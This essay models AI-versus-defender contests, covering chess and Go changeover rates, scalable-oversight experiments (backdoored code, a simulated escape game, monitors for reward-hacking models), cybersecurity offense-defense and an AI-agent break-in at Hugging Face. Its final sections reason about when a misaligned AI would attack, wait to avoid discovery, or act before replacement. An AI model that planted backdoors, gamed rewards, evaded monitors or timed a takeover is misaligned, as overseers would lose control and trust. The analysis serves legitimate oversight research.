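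In 2008 Rybka played Vadim Milov, who was rated 2705 and ranked 28th in the world. Milov scored half a point in two games on equal terms, and 1.5 out of 2 when Rybka gave up a pawn and let him move first. He also won a four-game match 2.5 to 1.5, despite playing Black in every game, when Rybka started without a rook and he started without a bishop or a knight. These games are too few to measure a pawn's value precisely, but a pawn was evidently enough to put a leading grandmaster roughly level with Rybka.

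By 2020, engines were strong enough to give up much more. The program Komodo, playing without one of its knights, lost 5–1 to the Australian grandmaster David Smerdon, although most commentators had favoured Komodo. An earlier version of Komodo was rated 3406 on the Swedish list, and a grandmaster rated 2500 would expect to score about half a point in a hundred games against it on equal terms. Scoring 83%, as Smerdon did with the extra knight, is equivalent to a gain of nearly 1,200 Elo points, or 22 years of progress at 54 points a year.

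Later in 2020, Komodo played Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, in eight 15-minute games and gave him two extra pawns. Nakamura lost five and drew three. If his rating was about 2750 and Komodo's about 3500, two pawns were worth roughly 500 points to him. A knight is conventionally worth three pawns, so the results of the two matches are roughly consistent.

These values probably overstate how long a handicap lasts. First, the Swedish ratings may exaggerate the gap between engines and people, which would inflate the estimated worth of the knight. Second, Komodo was an ordinary engine, which chooses moves as if its opponent were equally strong, whereas a player who starts a knight down needs to set traps and keep the position complicated. Programmers have since built LeelaQueenOdds, a chess program designed to play without its queen. The worth of a handicap therefore depends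 partly on whether the stronger side has practised playing with it.

A fixed handicap works like a one-time increase in the defenders' strength, so it only delays when machines overtake them. The delay was long in chess because a knight is worth so many rating points and engines gained only 54 a year. If an AI system gained 500 points a year in some contest, an advantage of the same size would delay it by a little over two years.

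### Go and backgammon

Go programs moved through the top of the human range much faster. In January 2015 Grace described them as not yet superhuman but getting close. Professionals then still gave the best programs a head start of several stones. In October 2015 Google DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0. In March 2016 it beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players, 4–1, and in May 2017 it beat the top-ranked Ke Jie 3–0.

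The best Go programs therefore went from almost no chance against the best players on equal terms to almost certain victory in at most 28 months. That implies an improvement of at least 330 Elo points a year, about six times the rate in chess. Go programs took decades to reach that point from a beginner's level, and most of that time passed before 2015. Their slow early progress did not indicate how fast the final stage would be.

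Chess and Go programs improved by different methods. Chess programs searched more positions each year on faster computers, and programmers refined how the programs evaluated them. AlphaGo combined search with neural networks trained on human games and on games against itself, and its developers could run it on far more hardware than earlier Go programs had used. A new method can therefore greatly shorten the time machines take to overtake human players, even when the rules and the opponents stay the same.

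In backgammon, machines took about two decades to cross the whole range of human skill. Grace notes that they crossed it within years in a few cases, mostly easy or narrow problems such as arithmetic.

### Estimated changeover times

The estimates below use different kinds of evidence. Where a record doesn't cover the full range from 10% to 90%, the time is extrapolated from its rate of improvement.

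| Contest | Evidence | Time from 10% to 90% | What stayed fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess, against a grandmaster at 2500 | Swedish ratings, 1990 to 2006 | 16 years | The human rating, by assumption |
| Chess, against a player at 2851 | Swedish ratings, 1998 to 2008 | 10 years | The human rating, by assumption |
| Chess, against people with international ratings | Sonas's 742 games | 25 years, extended | Nothing; both sides improved |
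| Chess, against American grandmasters | Harvard Cup, 1989 to 1995 | 24 years, extended | The type of opponent, though the players varied |
| Chess, against world champions | Matches of 1996 and 2006 | 32 years, extended | Neither the player nor the match rules |
| Chess, a six-game match | Calculated at 30 to 54 points a year | 5 to 9 years | The human rating, by assumption |
| Go, against the best professionals | Matches from 2015 to 2017 | At most 28 months | The rules, and roughly the human level |

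## How AI overseers fare as the capability gap widens

Board game results are weak evidence of how well an overseer catches misconduct. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tested something closer to an oversight contest. They had language models play games in which one model tries to get away with something and another tries to stop it, and measured how each side's results changed with capability. "Scalable oversight" refers to methods that let weaker overseers supervise stronger systems.

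### Two ratings for each model

The experiments used 14 language models, from the small Llama 3.2 3B to ChatGPT-4o, and nearly all of them played both overseer and overseen system against one another. Engels and colleagues fitted two Elo ratings to each model's results in each game, one for each role.

The measure of general capability was each model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The ratings ran from 1103 to 1377, a 274-point gap at which voters should prefer the strongest model to the weakest about 83% of the time.

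Plotting the game ratings against the Arena ratings gives one line for overseers and another for the models they oversee. Each line's slope is the number of points a model gains in the game per Arena point. The slope corresponds to b, the exponent that turns capability into strength in the changeover formula.

### Floors and ceilings

Engels and colleagues expected a straight line only in the middle of the range. A model needs some minimum capability, g₁, to play a game at all, and above some higher level, g₂, it already plays as well as anyone can. Between these levels, its game rating rises by α points for each point of general capability g:

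game rating = floor + α × (g − g₁)

Below g₁ the rating stays at the floor, and above g₂ it stays at the ceiling.

They tested this on a counting game. Two players take turns adding 1 to 4 to a count, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The first player can always win by reaching 1, 6, 11 and 16. Each model wrote a program to play. The weakest models' programs all played at about the same low level, and among stronger models, play improved roughly linearly with capability. The best models had found the winning method, so more capability did not improve their play. Some weaker models strayed from this pattern, possibly because Arena votes reflect people's preferences as well as a model's capability.

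In the oversight games, the models didn't always cover the whole curve. So each line included a floor or a ceiling only if, by a statistical rule, it improved the fit enough to justify the extra parameters.

### The four games

In Mafia, five villagers play against one secret Mafia member. Each night the Mafia member eliminates a villager, and each day the surviving players talk and vote to eliminate a suspect. The villagers count as the overseer and win if they vote out the Mafia member. Ratings in both roles rose roughly linearly with capability, and the villagers' ratings rose faster.

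In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question over three rounds, and a judge, the overseer, picks one. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that tend to elicit common misconceptions, the judges' ratings rose with capability while the debaters' stayed level. Two other question sets gave similar results. On a fourth set, of yes-or-no questions, both ratings were mostly flat. Each set had only 20 questions.

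Backdoor Code uses 225 programming problems. The overseen model has to alter a program so that it still passes its usual tests but gives a wrong answer on one particular input. The overseer inspects the program and wins if it flags the change. Both sides performed better as models became more capable, and the overseen side improved faster, though from a lower start. Even the strongest models got past the weakest overseers barely half the time.

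In Wargames, the overseen model plays an AI system trying to escape from a fictional company, and the overseer plays the company's monitoring system. Each side submits five actions for each of five simulated months. Another model, Gemini 2.0 Flash, narrates what happens and decides at the end whether the system escaped. Over 50 games for each pair of models, the overseers' ratings rose with capability, while the overseen models' ratings stayed mostly constant.

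| Game | Overseer's rating as capability rises | Overseen model's rating as capability rises |
|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises |
| Debate | Rises | Roughly flat |
| Backdoor Code | Rises | Rises faster, from a lower start |
| Wargames | Rises | Roughly flat |

### If the overseer stays the same

In Mafia, Debate and Wargames, overseers gain an advantage if both sides improve together. An overseer that stays the same does not, because its rating is fixed and its chances depend only on the slope of the overseen side, α. The changeover of 763 points in the game then takes 763/α points on Arena.

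Engels and colleagues plot the slopes and describe them in words, so the slopes below are examples, not measurements. The middle column assumes that a fixed overseer has an even chance of beating the weakest of the 14 models.

| Slope of the overseen side | Fixed overseer's chance against the strongest model | Arena points needed for the changeover |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | The changeover never comes |
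| 0.5 | 31% | 1,527 |
| 1 | 17% | 763 |
| 2 | 4% | 382 |

A complete changeover in who wins within the 274 points tested would need a slope of about 2.8. In Debate and Wargames, where the slope was close to zero, replacing the weakest overseen model with the strongest would hardly change who wins. In Mafia and Backdoor Code, a fixed overseer would win less often as the overseen model became stronger.

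The flat line in Debate depends on the rules, which give each debater an opponent of the same strength. When the debater defending the wrong answer improves, so does the one defending the right answer. An overseer who hears only one side lacks this protection. *Confirmation bias* (2025) summarises a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues in which a single adviser argued for an answer that was wrong half the time. Judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. An overseer reading an AI system's account of its own work is in much the same position, unless someone supplies an opponent.

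The flat line in Wargames is harder to interpret. Engels and colleagues suggest that stronger models may not have won more often because all the models followed broadly similar strategies. But every model might also have been below g₁, the point where added capability starts to matter. The results would look the same in either case, but only in the second would performance rise once models became capable enough. So if a fixed overseer has held up equally well against 14 models, those results don't show whether it would start losing more often to a stronger one.

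In Backdoor Code, by contrast, the overseen side may stop improving. More capable models won more often only because they more often produced an altered program that met the game's technical requirements. Among programs that met them, those from more capable models were no more likely to get past a given overseer. No model can meet the requirements more than 100% of the time, so the overseen side's win rate should level off unless later models also get better at passing inspection.

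### Chains of overseers

A company could use each new AI system to supervise the next, an approach Engels and colleagues call nested scalable oversight. People start with a weak model they trust and use it to oversee a slightly stronger one. If that works, the stronger model becomes the trusted overseer for the next step, and so on up to the system they want to control. The defenders need every step to succeed, just as an attacker with a multi-step plan does.

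Suppose both slopes are 1 and overseers have a built-in advantage of a points, meaning that an overseer's game rating is a points higher than that of an equally capable opponent. If the whole gap in general capability is d points and the chain covers it in n equal steps, the chance that every step succeeds is:

(1 / (1 + 10^((d/n − a)/400)))^n

More steps make each one easier but add more chances to fail. At a gap of 400 points, the formula gives these results:

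| Overseer's built-in advantage | 1 step | 2 steps | 4 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 6% | 2% |
| 400 points | 50% | 58% | 52% |
| 800 points | 91% | 94% | 93% |

Engels and colleagues prove that when both slopes are 1 and the game gives the overseer no built-in advantage, a chain is worse than a single step for every size of gap. When the overseer has an advantage, a chain helps more as the gap grows. If the gap and the advantage are both 800 points, one step succeeds 50% of the time, two steps 83% and five steps 88%.

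They then used the lines fitted to each game to find the number of steps with the best chance of success. At a gap of 400 points, that chance was 51.7% in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. If each side's game rating equalled its Arena rating, an overseer 400 points weaker would win 9.1% of the time in a single step. The best chains in Wargames and Backdoor Code therefore do about as well as that single step, and the best chain in Mafia does slightly better.

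Debate's 51.7% success rate is hardly better than the 50% a judge would get by tossing a coin, though *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) cites it as the highest of the four protocols. Engels and colleagues themselves point out that Debate's success rate levels off near 50% for this reason, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games.

The four percentages are also extrapolations. The strongest and weakest models were 274 points apart, so the estimates for a 400-point gap extend the fitted lines beyond the tested range and assume that no rating reaches a ceiling. A floor or ceiling just outside that range could change any of the percentages substantially.

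Even with a much higher success rate, the risk of failure would add up, because companies will need oversight to work repeatedly. Engels and colleagues define a "control half-life" as the time until the chance of having kept control falls to one half. If each round of oversight has a 1% chance of failing irrecoverably and the rounds are independent, the half-life is 69 rounds, or under six years at one round a month. The researchers contrast their results with American safety standards for nuclear reactors, which require the chance of core damage to be below 1 in 10,000 per year. Fifty games per pair of models are too few to measure a failure rate that low.

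### How close the games come to real oversight

All four games are simplifications. In Backdoor Code, the overseer appears to judge only programs that contain a planted flaw, so an overseer that flagged every program would do very well, though it would be useless in a company whose programs are mostly fine. In Wargames, the outcome depends on what a single model thinks would happen, and models that describe an escape may not be able to carry one out. Engels and colleagues prompted the overseen models to misbehave. They would have preferred to train them to behave adversarially, but the companies that own many of the models don't allow that.

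The steps in their chains are also independent, but real steps may not be. If a system got past its overseer and then oversaw the next system, every later step would fail too.

The models date from 2023 to early 2025, and their general capability is measured by Arena ratings, which are based on how often voters prefer a model's answers in chat. These ratings may be a poor guide to how well a model inspects programs or plans over several months. They also make the results hard to convert into dates. If the strongest model gained 100 Arena points a year, a slope of 1 would imply a changeover lasting nearly eight years against a fixed overseer. Both the yearly gain and the slope are guesses, and a measure that tracked the relevant skills better might give a quite different slope.

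### Later tests, some with human judges

One gap in that work was the lack of models trained to misbehave. In *Is It Thinking or Cheating?* (2025), researchers trained eight models to exploit loopholes in how their answers were scored, then had monitors of three sizes look for the cheating. Larger monitors did better, but going from 14 billion to 72 billion parameters helped little, and the stronger cheating models were harder to catch. This resembles the worst case for defenders, in which the overseer's skill nears its ceiling while the overseen model's skill keeps rising.

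How much an overseer gains from extra capability also depends on the protocol. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a cooperative procedure in which the advisers try to settle their differences step by step, using the same two advisers with judges of different strengths. The cooperative procedure beat debate by 6.3% with the weakest judge, but lost to it by 3.7% and 2.8% with stronger ones. Judges therefore gained more from extra capability in debate, and a weak overseer that can't improve may do better with a less demanding protocol. This result comes from only one pair of advisers, because with the other pair the judges hardly differed in ability.

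In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people, the overseers whose capability changes least. They collected 507 judgments from non-experts on little-known scientific and technical topics, such as the safety of mirror life. Each person chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. By design, about half the judges began with a mistaken view of the topic.

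Debate raised the share of correct answers from 41.3% to 57.6%, a gain of about 114 Elo points. When a single adviser argued for one answer, accuracy went from 51% to 49%, a difference that chance could easily explain. The gain from debate seems to come from having an opponent, as in the earlier comparison. Still, people who chose correctly between two answers 58% of the time were not reliable overseers. The 507 judgments cover five experiments, so each result is based on roughly a hundred people.

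Carro and colleagues used the same debater throughout, so their experiment shows how much debate helps people at one level of AI capability, but not whether the help lasts as debaters get stronger. The research they review has mixed results. In one study, training debaters to be more persuasive made weaker judges more accurate. In another, debaters trained against a weaker AI judge learned to exploit its mistakes.

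Debate had mixed effects on AI judges. It raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% but lowered Claude Sonnet 4's from 85% to 79%, although the drop could be due to chance. Both models could already answer most of the questions without debate, which left little room for it to help.

Adding judges didn't help the AI overseers either. Panels of three to seven models were no more accurate as a group after debating, regardless of size, while a weighted vote among people raised accuracy from 46% to 65%. On panels of similar models, a lone judge with the right answer was more likely to abandon it than a lone judge with the wrong answer was to correct it. The opposite was true on mixed panels.

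## Whether human defenders stay fixed

The changeover formula assumes that the defenders' strength stays the same while the AI system's grows. Clara Collier, who reviewed *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for the magazine Asterisk, objects to arguments that rest on this assumption. In a later discussion on LessWrong, she called taking over the world "a two-place function", meaning that whether an AI system can do it depends on its opponents as well as on the system, so no particular IQ is enough. She expects a wide range of capability in which AI systems surpass human experts but still can't take over alone. She thinks the outcome in that range depends on how people respond, including people who have AI systems of their own.

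A contest success function has two places in this sense, because the chance of winning depends on both A and D. Collier's range can be measured in doublings. If a system needs 30 times as much strength to take over as to outperform an expert, its strength has to double about five times in between, which takes about 20 months at four months per doubling. Collier also doubts that intelligence is the main obstacle. Biologists have told her that the bioengineering in takeover stories would need many slow real-world experiments. That would mean a low b in the changeover formula, where b is the exponent that turns capability into strength.

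Collier started the dispute with her review, *More Was Possible* (2025), which argued that if AI progress is continuous, even fairly fast, people will get more than one attempt at making a superintelligence safe. Max Harms, an AI safety researcher, wrote in a rebuttal that an AI system's failed takeover attempt might teach people something useful but would not give them experience with systems strong enough to succeed. He compared the situation to an asteroid discovered late. Earlier space missions help, but there is still only one chance to deflect it.

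Collier answered that this settles the matter by definition. A superintelligence capable of taking over the world can of course do so, but it isn't obvious that every misaligned superintelligence would be capable of it.

Other commenters debated how long defenders can keep up. One expected people to drop out of any chain of AI systems that control other AI systems, as they have in chess, where human help now makes a computer play worse. Another thought that the point of no return could come well before any open conflict, because societies grow more dependent on AI and find it harder to restrict. In the formula, this would lower the defenders' strength. A third agreed with Collier and expected people to release imperfect systems, see them fail and correct the next version, with no single system being decisive.

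Collier claims only that defenders might win. She says the book's case that they are certain to lose depends on undefended assumptions about how they would respond. Her point holds however steep the contest is, because an AI system is nearly certain to win eventually only if it keeps gaining on the defenders.

### When both sides choose how much to spend

Economists usually let both sides of a contest choose their effort. Suppose that each side's strength is its effectiveness multiplied by its spending, and that each side picks the spending that gives it the best expected gain after costs. An extra 1% of spending raises a side's chance of winning by about m × p × (1 − p) percentage points. Spending more is worthwhile until the last 1% costs as much as it brings in, which happens when:

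spending = m × p × (1 − p) × value of winning

The steepness m and the product p × (1 − p) are the same for both sides. So the two sides spend in proportion to how much they value winning, even if one is far more effective than the other.

*Payoff Shares in Two-Player Contests* (Häfner and Nöldeke, 2016) covers the case where both sides value the prize equally. Both sides then spend the same amount, so spending cancels out, and the AI system's odds of winning are the ratio of its effectiveness to the defenders', raised to the power m. If m is 1 and the AI system is twice as effective, it wins 67% of the time and each side spends 22% of the prize's value. If the system's effectiveness doubles every four months, its chance of winning follows the same S-curve as it would against defenders who never changed their spending.

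The defenders in this model respond as the AI system becomes more effective, but their response doesn't help them. Both sides spend more as the system approaches parity and less once it is ahead. At m = 1, each side spends about 10% of the prize when the system is an eighth as effective as the defenders, 25% at parity, and 10% again when it is eight times as effective.

This result holds only in fairly shallow contests. Häfner and Nöldeke prove that the stable pair of fixed budgets exists only if m is no greater than 1 divided by the stronger side's chance of winning. The limit is 2 when the sides are equal and about 1.4 when one is twice as effective. Above the limit, the weaker side would lose money on average and would do better to spend nothing. But if the weaker side reliably spent nothing, the stronger side could win by spending almost nothing, and then a modest budget would be worthwhile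 for the weaker side again. Neither side can settle on a fixed budget, so both have to vary their spending unpredictably.

Sahm (2022), in *Optimal Accuracy of Unbiased Tullock Contests with Two Heterogeneous Players*, uses a result by Ewerhart to show that each side's chance of winning then increases or decreases with m up to m = 2. From there on, however steep the contest, the chances stay the same as in an all-pay auction, in which the higher bidder always wins.

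Let s be the stronger side's overall advantage, its lead in effectiveness multiplied by its lead in stakes. In the all-pay auction, the weaker side gives up completely with probability 1 − 1/s. Otherwise both sides choose their strength at random from the same range, and each wins half the time. The weaker side's chance of winning is therefore 1/(2s). With equal stakes, the results differ greatly from those against defenders with a fixed budget:

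| AI system's effectiveness as a multiple of the defenders' | Its chance at m = 10, with equal and fixed budgets | Its chance at m = 10, when both sides choose their budgets | Chance that the defenders spend nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 72% | 55% | 9% |
| 2 | 99.9% | 75% | 50% |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 90% | 80% |
| 10 | Almost 100% | 95% | 90% |

When both sides choose their budgets, the AI system's chance of winning rises from 10% to 90% as its effectiveness grows 25-fold. That is 4.6 doublings, which take 19 months at four months per doubling, compared with two and a half months against fixed defenders at m = 10. Letting both sides choose their spending can therefore make a steep contest much less steep, but it doesn't change a contest at m = 1.

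The curve flattens because the stronger side knows that its opponent often gives up, so it sometimes spends little, and the weaker side occasionally wins as a result. The weaker side loses this chance if the stronger side can see the weaker side's budget before choosing its own, or if strength costs the stronger side almost nothing. Companies and governments often publish their budgets, and an AI system with spare computing power may have no reason to economise, so defenders probably shouldn't count on the flatter curve.

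### Stakes, and whether defenders can afford them

If the stakes differ, so does the spending, and in contests shallow enough for fixed budgets the AI system's odds become:

odds = (effectiveness ratio × stakes ratio)^m

Defenders who value winning ten times as much as the AI system does can offset a tenfold disadvantage in effectiveness, however steep the contest is. This seems to favour people, who would lose everything in the worst case. But the AI system might value winning just as highly, and nobody knows how to compare how much each side values it.

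Defenders can also spend only what they can raise. Suppose that m is 1 and the prize is worth 100 to the defenders and 10 to an AI system that is ten times as effective. The contest is then even, with the defenders spending 25 and the system spending 2.5. If the defenders can raise only 5, the system's best reply is to spend about 1.7, and it wins 78% of the time.

If the side that is behind starts to value winning more, the contest gets closer and both sides spend more, but if the side that is ahead does, the other side spends less. Defenders who realise how much they stand to lose only after falling behind would therefore still improve their chances, but the AI system would also have reason to try harder.

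### The paradox of power

The poorer side of a conflict sometimes gains on the richer one. In *The Paradox of Power*, Hirshleifer (1991) explains that this happens because the poorer side has an incentive to fight harder. He finds that the richer side pulls further ahead only if m, the decisiveness of the conflict, is high enough.

In a simple example, two sides have 80 and 40 units of resources. Each divides its resources between fighting and production, and they fight over everything they produce. The poorer side has less to lose by giving up production, because its opponent produces most of what they fight over. At m = 1, each side puts 30 units into fighting. Together they produce 60 units, and each gets 30 on average, even though the richer side started with twice as much.

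At m = 10, the poorer side puts all 40 of its units into fighting and the richer side puts in about 48. The richer side gets about 85% of the 32 units left, so it ends up nearly six times as well off as its opponent. The poorer side can therefore make up for having less by committing a larger share of its resources in a shallow contest, but not in a steep one.

The paradox helps whichever side is poorer, and at first that would be the AI system. People have most of the world's computers, money and factories but use nearly all of them for purposes other than defence, while a system with little computing power could devote all of it to the contest. If AI systems later controlled most of the economy, the paradox would help the people resisting them, provided the contest was still shallow.

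Laboratory evidence suggests that people don't give up as readily as the theory of steep contests predicts. In *Inequality and Competitive Effort*, Fallucchi, Ramalingam and colleagues had participants spend resources to win a prize in two-player Tullock contests, varying the players' resources, their abilities and what they could win. Unequal abilities produced the most total effort, and the disadvantaged players reacted very aggressively compared with their opponents. This is encouraging for defenders who fall behind, although a laboratory game with modest prizes is very different from a conflict with an AI system.

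### When both sides invest more

In the ratio form, doubling both sides' strength leaves the odds unchanged. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) argue in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that real conflicts often don't work this way. In their models, growth on both sides helps the attacker when investment is low and the defender when it is high.

One model covers "zero days", which are software flaws that an attacker has found and the defenders haven't. Suppose a system has ten flaws, and each side finds flaws at random in proportion to its effort, with one unit of effort finding one flaw. The defenders repair every flaw they find. The number of zero days is then the number of flaws that the attacker finds, multiplied by the share that the defenders have missed:

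| Defenders' effort | Zero days if the attacker's effort is equal | Zero days if the attacker's effort is three times as great |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 7 | 2.1 | 3 |
| 9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

When both sides search only a little, they tend to find different flaws, so the attacker finds some that the defenders miss. If they both search a lot, the defenders find nearly all the flaws, and even an attacker who makes three times the effort has almost nothing left to use.

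Better tools work like extra effort in this model. If both sides start with half a unit of effort and AI makes them ten times as good at finding flaws, the attacker's zero days rise from about 0.5 to 2.5. If both sides' ability then doubles, the attacker has none left. AI could therefore make computers less safe for a while and then much safer.

The same pattern appears in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model of a ground invasion. The defenders guard ten points along a border and can't tell where the attack will come. The attacker needs twice the defenders' numbers to break through at a point, and at most one unit of troops can usefully fight there. With one unit on each side, the attacker sends its whole unit to one point and gets 0.8 units through. With two or three units each, it gets 1.2 through. With five or more, the defenders have at least half a unit at every point, so no attackers get through.

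Garfinkel and Dafoe list conditions that together produce this pattern:

- A defender who fully covers a point can hold it.
- With enough investment, the defender can fully cover every point.
- At lower levels of investment, the attacker can find gaps.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails everywhere, and achieves something if it succeeds anywhere.

Missile defence probably fails the second condition. If a ship fires one interceptor at each incoming missile and half the interceptors miss, ten missiles produce five hits and a hundred produce fifty. Extra interceptors can't fill the space around the ship because they would get in one another's way, so growth on both sides keeps helping the attacker. Garfinkel and Dafoe think drones might be able to saturate the space around a target, but they aren't sure.

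Oversight seems to meet the second condition more easily than the first. An AI overseer could read every line of code another system writes, but the experiments with hidden flaws show that an overseer can miss a flaw in a program it has read. More reading would not eliminate missed flaws unless the overseer also got better at recognising them.

The zero-day model has a weakness too, because it assumes that nobody adds new flaws during the contest. Garfinkel and Dafoe say that defence would have a decisive long-run advantage only if defenders could find large majorities of their flaws faster than new ones appeared. But the model also assumes that the two sides find flaws independently. If both use similar AI tools, they will probably find many of the same flaws, which helps the defenders because they can repair what the attacker would have found. Garfinkel and Dafoe therefore consider the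 short-term effect of automation ambiguous.

### Defenders with the same tools

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the AI tools that help attackers find flaws also help defenders, who can use them to find and repair the flaws first.

Some companies already use AI to defend their software, so the strength of their defenders is not fixed. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, report that Google used AI to find a flaw that human reviewers had missed in SQLite, a database engine, and repaired it before release. They expect that teams of AI agents may soon search all the software that companies like Google rely on. These companies have skilled staff, face frequent attacks by governments and spend heavily on security.

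Murphy and Stone mainly argue, though, that most organisations are nothing like Google. They cite a 2025 British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks of release. Only 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any cybersecurity training in the past year. Many companies also depend on old software that is expensive to replace.

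Delays in repairing flaws matter because a flaw stays open on every computer that hasn't installed the maker's fix. An older study that Murphy and Stone cite found that attackers took about three weeks on average to turn a flaw into a working attack, so a company that updated within two weeks was often ahead of them. If AI cuts that time to a few days, the same company is usually behind, even though it updates as quickly as before. Murphy and Stone conclude that organisations that lag today must aim to be faster than today's best defenders.

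A repair delay also changes the zero-day model. Suppose defenders repair only 80% of the flaws they find before an attacker can use them. If there are ten flaws and both sides find all of them, the attacker can still use two. Defenders have already found every flaw, so they can reduce that number only by repairing faster.

Companies' neglect of security has been partly rational, because attacks need skilled people and there have been far fewer skilled attackers than vulnerable companies. An attack that costs $10,000 and has a 5% chance of earning $50,000 loses money on average, so it isn't worth launching. If AI lowers the cost to $1,000, the same attack becomes profitable even though the company's defences haven't changed. Murphy and Stone therefore expect many more attacks on companies that attackers used to ignore.

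Companies also tend to undervalue what they are protecting, and high stakes help defenders only if the people who set the budgets take them into account. Murphy and Stone note that a company whose customers' data leaks rarely has to pay for the harm to those customers. In the spending model, a company that bears only a tenth of the damage spends as if the stakes were a tenth as high. At m = 1, this turns an even contest into one that the attacker wins 91% of the time.

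On adoption, *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) similarly argues that better defensive tools may exist in theory, but many organisations struggle with basic security, and attackers need only a single weakness. It also raises the possibility of "flash attacks", which would compromise a system within minutes, before any person could respond, so only defences already running could help.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) leaves the question open. It notes that tools for finding flaws can help either side, and that AI developed for defence may also speed up attacks. It also cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. The evidence supports Collier's view that the outcome depends on the response, but it also shows that the response varies enormously between defenders. A few large companies may gain strength almost as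 quickly as attackers do, while thousands of smaller ones stay nearly as fixed as the changeover formula assumes.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI had been testing for cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents attacked a company outside the test, so the incident was a failure of oversight as well as security. The defenders detected and contained the attack, but one incident can't show how steep the contest was, because nobody has measured either side's strength.

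A successful attack can also lead defenders to improve their security. Murphy and Stone report that companies that neglect security tend to increase their spending on it sharply after an attacker gets in.

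## How a steep contest affects when each side acts

An AI system that can choose when to attack may wait until its chance of winning is high enough. Defenders would then see years of quiet followed by an attack even if that chance had risen slowly, so an attack without warning doesn't prove that a contest is steep. Steepness does affect how long the dangerous part of the quiet period lasts and how the two sides bargain during it.

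### The chance at which attacking pays

Suppose that winning is worth W to the AI system, that staying put is worth S, and that a failed attack costs it L. An attack with a chance p of success is then worth p × W − (1 − p) × L on average. That is more than S when:

p > (S + L) / (W + L)

With W at 100 and S and L both at 50, the threshold is 100/150, or 67%. For the system's chance of winning to rise from 10% to 67%, its odds have to rise 18-fold, which takes 4.2/m doublings of relative strength. If its strength doubles every four months while the defenders' strength stays fixed, this takes about 17 months at m = 1, five and a half months at m = 3, and less than two months at m = 10.

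The threshold varies a lot with the system's situation. In these examples winning is always worth 100:

| The system's situation | S | L | Chance it needs | Strength it needs, as a multiple of the defenders' (m = 1) | m = 3 | m = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| It already has most of what it wants | 90 | 50 | 93% | 14 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| It has something to gain and something to lose | 50 | 50 | 67% | 2 | 1.3 | 1.07 |
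| It expects its operators to replace it soon | 10 | 10 | 18% | 0.22 | 0.61 | 0.86 |

Defenders can delay an attack by making peace more valuable to the system, but the delay is much shorter in a steep contest. If S rises from 50 to 90 at m = 1, the system must become seven times as strong before it attacks, which takes 11 months. At m = 10, it must become only 1.2 times as strong, which takes about five weeks.

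The threshold is the lowest chance at which attacking beats never attacking. A system whose chances are still rising does better to wait longer, and what limits its patience is the risk that defenders find it out first. Suppose that each month there is a chance h that they discover its intentions and shut it down, which is as bad for it as a failed attack. Its best moment to attack comes when its chance of winning is:

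p = 1 − h/g

g is the monthly growth of the system's log-odds, which is 0.69 × m divided by the doubling time in months. With a 2% monthly risk of discovery and a four-month doubling time, the system waits for an 88% chance at m = 1, 96% at m = 3 and 99% at m = 10. Waiting is more worthwhile in a steep contest because a few more weeks turn a good chance into a near certainty. Anything the system gains while it waits would make it wait even longer.

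All of this assumes that the side that waits becomes more capable. But a single AI model stays roughly as capable as its training made it, and most of the growth comes from its successors, so it gains from waiting only if it expects them to pursue the same goals. If it expects its developers to replace it with a model that has different goals, it has to choose between acting at poor odds and never acting.

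### Failed attempts as warnings

An AI system that judges its chances well and can wait won't attack until it is likely to succeed. If it waits for an 88% chance of success, defenders will probably lose to its first attack, with no earlier incident to learn from. Until then, they would see no attacks, just as they would with a harmless system.

The reason to expect warnings is that AI systems differ and make mistakes. Suppose the three systems in the table exist at once and grow at the same rate. The one that expects its operators to replace it attacks first, when its chance of winning is 18%, and probably fails. At m = 1, it attacks two years before the most contented system would. At m = 10, it attacks only ten weeks before, because the strengths at which the three systems attack are so close together.

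A system that overestimates its relative strength twofold attacks one doubling, or four months, too early, however steep the contest is. If it attacks when it believes it has a 67% chance of winning, its actual chance is 50% in a shallow contest with m = 1, 20% at m = 3 and 0.2% at m = 10. An overconfident system therefore almost always fails in a steep contest, and its failure gives defenders four months' notice before systems that judge their strength better would attack.

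The more systems there are, the more the most overconfident one overestimates its strength. If a hundred systems each misjudge their strength independently, typically by half a doubling, the most optimistic will be wrong by about one and a quarter doublings and will act five months early. But copies of one model probably share the same error, so a hundred copies may give defenders little more warning than one.

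Defenders also have to recognise a failed attempt. If an overseer blocks an odd command, the operators may treat the command as a malfunction. The break-in at Hugging Face shows that AI agents do sometimes act against defenders who can contain them, but nobody has shown that those agents were trying to gain lasting control, so the break-in is weak evidence about whether a system with that aim would be as hasty.

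### The bargaining model of war

Besides choosing when to attack, the two sides could make a deal. Fighting destroys things they could have shared, so there is usually some division that both prefer to war. In *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, Powell compares the puzzle of why wars still happen to the puzzle of why strikes do, since strikes also hurt both sides. The bargaining model of war, which the political scientist James Fearon set out in 1995, treats wars as failures to reach or keep such a deal.

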